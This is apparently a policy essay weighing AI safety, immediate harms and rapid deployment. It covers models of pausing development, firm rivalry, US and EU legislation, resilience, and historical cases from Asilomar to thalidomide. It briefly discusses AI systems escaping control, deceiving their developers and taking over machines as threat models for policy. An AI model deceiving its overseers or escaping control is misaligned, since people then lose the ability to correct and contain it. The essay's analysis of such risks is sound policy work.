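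The ceiling alone gives much less protection than it seems to. A total risk of 4.9% a month can add up to as much as 77% over 30 months, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The year-long plan does better because it keeps the monthly risk far below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that cares about the cumulative risk should therefore limit it as well as the monthly risk.

Gan's results also complicate the case for pausing late. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons carry over to later models, a year's pause works best at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, it is best to begin after about nine months. Even then, the risk is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. By the last weeks, the existing model is so dangerous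 that a pause adds more risk than it removes.

### The number nobody has measured

Estimates of how quickly safety work reduces risk vary widely. In Gan's central estimate, a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of the later danger, which corresponds to a rate, k, of about 1 a year. McAleese's guess implies a rate of about 0.02, one-fiftieth as much. If the starting risk is 50%, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to wait three years at the higher rate and to launch immediately at the lower one.

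Some of the difference may be real. McAleese wrote in 2022, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that current AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But researchers can't directly measure the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe. They can count how many planted faults a new method finds, or how often a model breaks its instructions, but they have to guess how an improvement in these counts changes that chance. They also need to know whether a method that works on today's model will work on a much stronger one. If half of what they learn doesn't carry over, even Gan's central value is too low for his year-long plan to succeed.

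Slowing AI development can do harm if safety research achieves little. People die of ordinary causes while they wait in Bostrom's model, and they live with dangerous AI models for longer in Gan's. Gan tests a rule that sets aside 25% of a company's computing power for safety research and cuts the share for making models more capable from 50% to 7.7%. If the safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

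Better evidence would therefore be valuable whichever model is more accurate. In Gan's scenario, a regulator that could rule out productivity below 1, instead of only below 0.69, could keep both promises while giving up less than a third as much in services. If the evidence showed that safety research hardly worked, people who count only those alive today would have less reason to wait for it, while those who also count future generations would have more reason not to build the system until someone found a better method.

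### What rivalry does to the chosen speed

In all these models, one decision-maker chooses the pace. In practice, a company that stops to do safety research has to consider what its rivals will do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

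*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. A firm that stops developing its technology can't start again. Using existing technology doesn't add to the risk, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

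At first, the profits from advancing exceed the risk, and each firm continues whatever the other does. Beyond a certain level, each would rather stop, provided that its rival stops too. If each can immediately see what the other is doing, neither goes past that level, because each can stop knowing that its rival will see this and no longer have a reason to continue.

Even with perfect information, though, rivalry can push technology well beyond the point where a firm with no serious competitor would stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm would stop at a technology level of about 1.9 if its rival never advanced. Two evenly matched firms can both continue to about 3.5, where the risk of disaster builds up almost twice as fast.

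Matters are much worse when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the risk continues in the meantime. If noticing takes too long, neither firm may ever find it worthwhile to stop first, and disaster is then certain. The late pause that Bostrom recommends is vulnerable to this problem because he puts the leading developer's advantage at only a few months.

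Fudenberg and Koh also model trust, supposing that each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, two sensible firms almost always stop.

Faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust. If a firm will soon learn that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to keep going until it has proof. When both firms wait for proof, an agreement to stop early can collapse. Much faster detection restores the agreement, because each firm can then count on the other to respond almost at once. An inspection system that reports every few months might therefore do less to end a race than one that reports every day.

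Ending the race would not make the remaining risk acceptable. Firms in this model lose only their profits in a disaster, so even a firm without a rival might accept more risk than a government that also considered everyone else's lives.

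## Which policies serve several priorities and which force a choice

The models of delay mostly assume that gaining safety means losing time. Most AI laws require something less demanding than a delay. A company that has to report accidents or let outsiders test its models can keep releasing products, and people with different priorities may each have a reason to support such a law.

### Proposals for ending the quarrel

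One way to end the dispute is to look for measures that both sides can support for different reasons, as Baum (2018) did in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He noticed that the two sides partly share a moral principle, that all people count equally. This belief leads some people to fight racial bias and others to give future generations as much weight as the living, which makes today's bias seem small by comparison.

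Baum wanted to replace the division over dates with one between people who develop AI to benefit society and people who pursue it as an intellectual challenge. He saw three kinds of work that both of the old camps could support:

- Persuading AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work.
- Research on faults that weak and strong systems share. His example was a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing accidents, which people in both camps praised.
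- Policy on current AI, which brings technical experts into government and teaches lawyers how the systems work.

He suggested starting with present problems because most researchers and politicians already care about them. His new dividing line doesn't help with rapid deployment, though, because Marc Andreessen also says he wants AI to benefit society and thinks going faster is the way to do it.

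Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide between these concerns "a mistake" and wanted more attention to the connections between them. The main connections are research and institutions. Research that makes today's systems more reliable may carry over to stronger ones, though how much is uncertain, as it was in the models of delay. A government agency set up for present problems will still exist when harder ones arrive.

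In their 2023 article *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher call for better debate more than for shared projects. They want people to assess a particular risk separately from the politics of risk. Someone could then agree with Timnit Gebru that executives use talk of extinction to avoid oversight, and still judge the risk of extinction on the evidence.

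*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people who can't agree on principles agree on a specific decision and leave the principles aside. Governments did this when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas think it suits cases where the disagreement won't end soon and a practical problem is urgent. For example, one person might want researchers to be careful about what they publish because criminals could use it, and another because it could speed up the open development of advanced AI, but both can sign the same guidelines. They also expect agreement in the areas of military AI, disinformation and manipulation by unaccountable systems.

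They argue from history that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the field responsibly. A few chosen cases can't establish a rule, but they make the idea plausible.

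Stix and Maas also explain how such agreements fail. The parties haven't said what the agreement rests on, so nobody knows when it will break down. A quick deal can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is agreement on a vague principle, such as "developers should act responsibly", which settles neither the theory nor the practice.

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), makes the more political argument that each kind of risk strengthens the case for regulating AI. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to cover new dangers instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe can also win votes from people who care little about discrimination or privacy. The paper's main example is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find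 its faults. The same exercise can show that a model produces abusive text, that users can easily manipulate it, or that it contains dangerous information.

Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that work on one kind of risk will impede work on another. That is too optimistic for agencies with few testers, since testers working on one risk have less time for others. They also consider it an advantage that rules on present harms might discourage companies from releasing models openly, which many researchers and small companies would see as a loss.

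*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues on causal rather than political grounds that existing AI can act as an existential risk factor. This is Toby Ord's term for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that rivalry over AI could worsen relations between the United States and China, discourage safety precautions and divert money from other dangers. They also describe how state surveillance and the power of large technology companies could raise the risk.

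This resembles the accumulative path to catastrophe, except that the final disaster might be a nuclear war or a pandemic that no AI system started. The argument gives longtermists a reason to care about some present problems. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a hypothesis about causes without estimating the size of the effects, so a minister can't tell whether the next million pounds would be better spent on calming an arms race or on studying how to control advanced AI. The argument also applies to some harms much more than others, since there are few ways an unfair student loan could contribute to extinction.

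In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups tried something close to what Stix and Maas had proposed, in a joint letter to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, but also Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. They agreed on three demands: binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

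The agreement had specific terms rather than vague principles, but they favoured one side. The letter justified the demands by citing the catastrophic and possibly existential risks of advanced AI. It left protections for children who use chatbots out of the minimum, listing them among other measures that deserve attention, and it didn't mention discrimination or lost jobs.

### Eight measures compared

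Whether a measure serves several priorities depends on what it does in practice. The table lists the main ways that eight measures help and hinder each priority.

| Measure | Long-term AI safety | Immediate harms | Rapid deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Gives warning of failures such as loss of control, but too late if the first failure is irreversible | Exposes wrongful decisions and fraud, if the law counts them as incidents | Helps engineers find faults, but adds paperwork and bad publicity |
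| Disclosure of safety tests | Lets outsiders check claims about dangerous abilities, but may help attackers | Helps if companies must also publish tests for bias and error | Helps customers choose, at little cost |
| Independent evaluation | Can find dangers that a company misses or hides | Can find bias too, but competes for the same testers | Builds trust, but can hold up a release |
| Liability | Makes companies more careful, but no payment could make up for extinction | Compensates victims who can prove what harmed them | Reassures customers, but may keep useful products off the market |
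| Bias audits | Train auditors, but reveal little about catastrophic dangers | Find discrimination in hiring, lending and benefits | Burden the many organisations that use AI |
| Limits on open release of weights | Keep it possible to withdraw a dangerous model | Make some abuse harder, but stop outsiders from examining models for bias | Deprive small companies and scientists of models they can adapt |
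| Compute thresholds | Aim rules at the largest models, but miss dangerous smaller ones | Leave out most of the systems that harm people now | Spare small developers |
| Pause | Gives researchers time, if rivals also stop | Leaves systems in use as they are, but gives regulators time to catch up | Delays the benefits of every new model |

Incident reporting, disclosure, independent evaluation and liability can serve all three priorities, but only if legislators define them broadly. A narrow definition can easily leave out immediate harms, as a bill in Congress shows. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act covered catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or do at least $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Companies would have to report harm from such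 a risk, theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Under that definition, nobody would have to report most of the immediate harms that courts and regulators have documented. The deepfake fraud against Arup cost about $25 million, a fortieth of the threshold. Harms from Michigan's fraud-detection program would also go unreported, because the law would apply only to the largest AI models. Both camps could therefore campaign for incident reporting and get a law that does little about immediate harms.

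An agency with a small staff can't investigate every wrong answer, so it has good reason to define incidents narrowly. But even a narrow definition takes time to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't decided which incidents companies must report.

Independent evaluation depends on having enough skilled people. In June 2026 a draft bill in Congress proposed $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which then had $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan that would require tests before release but would not let the centre block a model. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model. A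 shortage of testers would weaken safety under such a deadline and make customers wait longer without one. In either case, more money for testers would ease the conflict between safety and rapid deployment.

Liability depends less on the kind of harm, since courts can hear small claims as well as large ones. Its weakness is that claims are hard to prove. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. Disclosure and liability therefore work better together than alone.

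Compute thresholds, which limit a rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, help reconcile safety with deployment but do little about immediate harms. The July FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fell on companies with revenue above $5 billion that had also spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so they were unlikely to affect a start-up. The same thresholds would leave out nearly all the software that decides who gets a job or a loan. The Act also let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would be a serious flaw if smaller models became dangerous.

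Bias audits matter most for ordinary systems in banks, personnel departments and benefits offices, and contribute little to the control of advanced AI. A legislature can require audits and also pass rules for advanced AI, but neither substitutes for the other.

Limits on open release divide people within each camp. Some people who worry about extinction may want dangerous models to stay where a company can switch them off, while others may fear the power this would give a few companies. People who investigate bias may want to examine a model's weights, while those who help victims of abusive deepfakes may want fewer models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The trade-off depends heavily on which models are limited. Limiting those that can break into well-defended networks would hinder most scientists little, but limiting all open models would hinder them a great deal.

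A pause forces the clearest choice between priorities. It denies supporters of rapid deployment what they most want, and it does not directly help someone whom an agency has wrongly accused of fraud. Advocates therefore have to justify it almost entirely by the long-term danger. Their case depends on how likely that danger is and how productive safety research would be during the pause, both of which remain uncertain in the models of delay.

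### What passed in California and New York

In American state legislatures, laws that rely on disclosure have done better than laws that rely on control, as expected if cheap disclosure is easier to agree on than costly control. The table shows the status of the main laws and bills in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, outside audits, ability to shut models down, lawsuits by the state | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
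| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Rules for both general models and high-risk uses | Partly in force, with most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
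| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification, emergency orders | July version in House committees; sponsor has published a revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Before the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, liability | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models, identified by a compute threshold, to hire outside auditors, report incidents and keep the ability to shut down the copies of a model under their control. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. Supporters of open models feared that developers would stop publishing weights rather than risk a lawsuit over what other people did with them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

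SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the incident reports and published safety plans but dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown duty. The surviving measures were the ones that slow deployment least. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check the disclosures and learn what a stricter law would need. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to improve its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

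New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that, of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires third-party audits. Those audits were among the provisions California gave up.

All these laws deal with catastrophic risk. California handled deepfakes in separate bills, so each camp got its own law and nobody had to find the kind of measure Baum or Stix and Maas had in mind, one that served both. This works in a state legislature that passes hundreds of bills a year, but it is much harder in Congress, where one AI bill may be the only chance for years.

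### The European Union's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Separate duties apply to high-risk uses, such as software that helps choose job applicants, grade students or decide who receives benefits. Providers of those systems must check their data for bias, keep records and make sure people can oversee the results.

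The EU's duties for general models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk uses were due a year later, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The rules that would most help people whom AI harms today will take effect more than two years after the rules on the most powerful models.

The European Commission argued for the postponement on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and that the rules would burden European business. Concern about extinction did not drive the decision, so it doesn't support the distraction claim, although it may appear to. The delay favored rapid deployment at the expense of addressing immediate harms. The number of organizations affected probably mattered as well. A few developers make the most powerful models, whereas many thousands of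 firms and public bodies supply or use high-risk systems, so delaying the rules for high-risk systems had more supporters.

The postponement also shows a limit of trying to serve everyone with one law. Putting two kinds of duty in the same act helped both pass, but legislators still separated them later.

### The bargain over state laws in Congress

The hardest bargaining in Washington has been over state AI laws. AI companies want one national rule instead of fifty state ones, and some members of Congress have offered that in exchange for federal safety duties. The industry's first attempt, a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill, offered little in return. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

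The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, was a compromise that combined disclosure duties for the largest developers with a three-year bar on state rules for AI development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some grassroots activists on both the left and the right wanted far-reaching state rules, and that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called overriding the states a "non-starter". The draft also left out bias. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called this unsurprising because the subject had become unacceptable to Republican legislators.

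That omission should worry anyone who hopes that the two camps will gain support together. Concern about catastrophe can attract conservatives who have little interest in discrimination, as Tokson and colleagues predicted. But they may support the bill only if it leaves discrimination out. An agreement between long-term safety advocates and one party can therefore weaken protections against immediate harms, even if nobody intends it.

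After seven weeks of comments came the FRONTIER Act, which had a narrower override of state law, according to Capitol Releases. It still displaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it preserved state rules on how businesses use AI, the protection of minors and what states buy. A state could therefore regulate biased hiring software. The consumer group Public Knowledge supported the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, found a drafting flaw that would keep the ban on state laws in place even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties. The public would then have neither the state laws nor the federal duties.

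The bill went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill with another exchange, in which the federal government would gain power to block unsafe models and states would lose their AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

By December the bills' terms had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals and reports that none of the three overrides stronger state laws. The change may have weakened support for the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte co-led the original but has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

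### The three proposals of December 2026

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require of companies.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private verification organisations. In the July version, each of the largest developers would choose and hire one from a licensed list, and this verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to make a calculation for which the models of delay give widely different results. The rules for emergencies were clearer. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on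 preliminary evidence and for 90 days at a time after a written finding.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. He had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The Trump administration already does something similar to approval before release, even though this seems to conflict with rapid deployment. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that officials allowed a broad launch in July 2026. A law could make such decisions more predictable for companies by setting out the grounds for them and a way to appeal.

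The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government testers would work inside companies and examine models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This rule could help victims of ordinary harms, for example if an AI agent deleted a stranger's files. It would probably do less for someone rejected by a lending model, because the lender meant the model to make that decision.

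Under the draft, the regulator could also make a company set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow and stick to them, and could require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Because the regulator would choose the limits later, legislators who disagree about a pause could vote for the same text. That is an incompletely theorised agreement in the strict sense, and it has the weakness Stix and Maas described, because the disagreement would return the first time the regulator tried to slow a company down.

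Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the bill's only Republican sponsor, has presented it as a matter of clear rules and outside checks. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also quotes her as supporting room for states to set their own safeguards. Jacobs, a Democrat, stresses public safety and companies' failure to police themselves. The two can support the same bill for different reasons, without sharing a theory of AI risk.

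Timing is the draft's main weakness. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as Gan's scenario lasts at full speed. Companies and officials need some time to prepare, but it would be better to start the duties that need the least preparation, such as incident reports, before the rest.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Targeted News Service carried the release of the SAFE AI text on 2 December, but the sponsors have not yet introduced it as a bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help supporters of stricter rules, but they will still need President Trump's signature, and in September he rejected a slowdown.

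A Democratic Congress might also address the two sets of harms together again. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined six principles for legislation on both catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Principles are easier to combine than duties, so the test will be whether a bill gives investigators of present harms any staff or powers.

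### Putting resilience at the centre

Laws on developers try to stop harm at its source, while resilience helps society withstand and recover from harm, whichever AI system causes it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and argue that it "must become central". They regard alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals, as only one of many defences.

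Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, in which case no rule for a few developers can contain every danger. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle in society. They attribute this view to many AI executives and to critics who see slower development as the main protection. They also reject the view that existing institutions are fixed and AI must fit around them.

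Resilience is appealing as common ground among these priorities. A hospital that can keep working after a network attack is safer whether the attacker is a teenager using an open model or an advanced AI system. A benefits office that can quickly restore wrongly stopped payments protects people from errors in both current and future software. Neither measure delays new models or requires a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

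The position still involves choices. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, because they think such limits can preserve existing arrangements in ways that hurt the public. Many people who put immediate harms first would defend some of these limits. Resilience is also expensive, because thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies have to improve their defences, while a safeguard in one widely used model can protect all of them at once.

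A deeper objection is that resilience can't help when recovery is impossible, as it would be if everyone were dead or an AI system held power that nobody could take back.

Stronger institutions and defenses can't undo an irreversible collapse, but they could block some of the paths to one. A collapse may be irreversible partly because society was too fragile to stop it. Better institutions could stop smaller harms early, before they accumulate into a collapse. If someone uses AI to make a pathogen, early detection and stocks of protective equipment could keep an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe. If an AI system escapes control, secure networks would leave it fewer machines to take over, though such obstacles might do little against a system far more capable than its defenders.

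Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 5%, with three percentage points coming from disasters that a well-prepared society could contain and two from a sudden loss of control that no preparation outside the laboratory could stop. Resilience measures that prevented two-thirds of the first group would lower the total to 3%, a large gain, but further spending on them could never bring it below 2%. Nobody knows the real split, and people who disagree about resilience often disagree mainly about this.

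Kapoor and colleagues believe institutions can adapt because AI's effects will spread slowly. They report that when leading AI agents tried to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If AI began to improve itself quickly, hospitals and power companies might not have the years they need to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can give institutions more time, so resilience and slower development partly complement each other. A government that can't rule out an irreversible loss of control also needs measures that work before it happens, including tests that can detect the danger and the legal power to stop a model that fails them.

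## What early caution did for earlier technologies

Governments and scientists have often had to act before a danger was certain, and both sides of the AI debate cite the results as evidence. Advocates of early caution point to recombinant DNA and the ozone layer, while critics point to nuclear power and slow drug approval.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. If the virus could also cause cancer in people, the bacteria might spread it. Berg put the experiment on hold.

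Two years later biologists had an easy way to combine DNA from any two organisms, so many laboratories could make recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to suspend some of these experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied, including those who disagreed with the request. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide what to do next. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes researchers as excited about making drugs such as insulin but terrified of creating a disease by accident. One participant told Michigan Public (2025) that most people there were more excited than worried.

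They agreed to resume the work with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The precautions included sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria meant to die outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the country's biologists, required its grant recipients to follow the resulting guidelines. Companies followed them too, although they weren't required to.

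The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, and the NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines until they placed few limits on research. The pause had held up some promising experiments for about seven months. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for most of the dispute that followed, describes half a decade of angry hearings, draft laws and lawsuits. But bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, so the field did not lose much time. The caution also made laboratories safer, because many newcomers had never learned to handle microbes properly. The conference influenced the design of the biosafety levels that laboratories still use, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released*.

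Asilomar's precautions therefore imposed little burden and guarded against a danger that never came. Grace doubts that they would have been enough if the danger had been real. If a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better precautions halve that rate, they prevent half the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches. If the organism can destroy civilisation, the same precautions only delay the destruction by about a month.

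The participants also had their own interests. Many hoped to avoid government regulation, and they tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. A law professor's talk on who would pay if someone got hurt frightened them into stricter recommendations. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) considers self-regulation by scientists Asilomar's main legacy. Companies that want to police themselves can cite Asilomar as a precedent, but most of the scientists there depended on a public funder that could enforce the rules.

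### Secrecy before the atomic bomb

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI and wanted to know whether anyone had successfully prepared for a new danger many years ahead. Asilomar was a poor example because the experiments were already possible, although the danger was new and people could not safely learn about it by trial and error. The biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The participants also had many eminent scientists on their side.

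MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's study of a campaign by the physicist Leó Szilárd. Szilárd predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce an enormously powerful bomb. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, 11 years before anyone built such a bomb. He may have wanted to keep the technology secret or to interest the military, but the patent did neither.

Szilárd later persuaded other physicists to withhold many sensitive results. This effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, insisted on publishing a paper on the neutrons that uranium atoms release when they split. Several countries then started nuclear weapons programmes. Grace thinks his campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

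In 1939, Szilárd also got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up in response did not seem to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb. Szilárd's forecasts were excellent, but they gave him little control over what governments did.

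### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. They had worked out the chemistry but had no measurements showing that the ozone layer was thinning. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

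Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. As the evidence grew stronger, they amended the treaty to eliminate the gases altogether. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide costs up to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits to fishing, farming and materials at $459 billion, without counting health benefits. In 2009 NASA scientists estimated that if CFC production had kept growing, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the treaty to prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

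The ozone case strongly supports acting on incomplete proof, but governments did not act on theory alone. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole helped persuade them. The chemical company DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when stricter rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they seemed likely. Regulation therefore helped create the substitutes that made a complete phase-out affordable.

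### The price of holding back nuclear power

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. The paper assumes that without reactors, countries would have burned coal for about 95% of the missing electricity and gas for the rest. It multiplies the electricity each fuel would have supplied by the deaths that fuel causes per unit of electricity.

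| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 |
| Nuclear | 0.07 |

The same method gives an estimate of about 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power over the period. Kharecha and Hansen think this figure may be far too high, because a United Nations committee could conclusively attribute only 43 deaths to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

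Kharecha and Hansen's figure measures the lives that working reactors saved. Using it to estimate the lives lost because caution kept reactors from being built requires knowing what those reactors would have replaced. By their death rates, a large reactor that produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year prevents roughly 225 deaths a year if it replaces coal, but only about 22 if it replaces gas. These rates could be about four times too high or too low. Sovacool and colleagues criticised the study, and Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment* (2013) that they had never presented nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels.

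It is also unclear how much caution contributed to the slowdown. By late 1975, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine, years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that is usually described as the turning point for American nuclear power. They did so mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. Safety rules also made reactors more expensive, though people disagree about how much.

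People in the 1970s already knew that coal smoke killed, since the London smog of 1952 had caused thousands of deaths. A country that burned more coal for fear of a reactor accident replaced a rare, dramatic danger with a common one that received less attention.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that West Germans had been buying since 1957. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. She had read reports of nerve damage and asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German maker withdrew thalidomide because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 in the United States, where the American company had handed out samples.

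The next year Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had since fallen from about 42 a year to 16, and concluded that the law had harmed patients more than it helped them. The law can't have caused the whole fall, because fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared Britain and the United States, estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. American caution had kept practolol out, but it also delayed safer drugs of the same type that saved lives after heart attacks. The FDA didn't approve one for that purpose until 1981.

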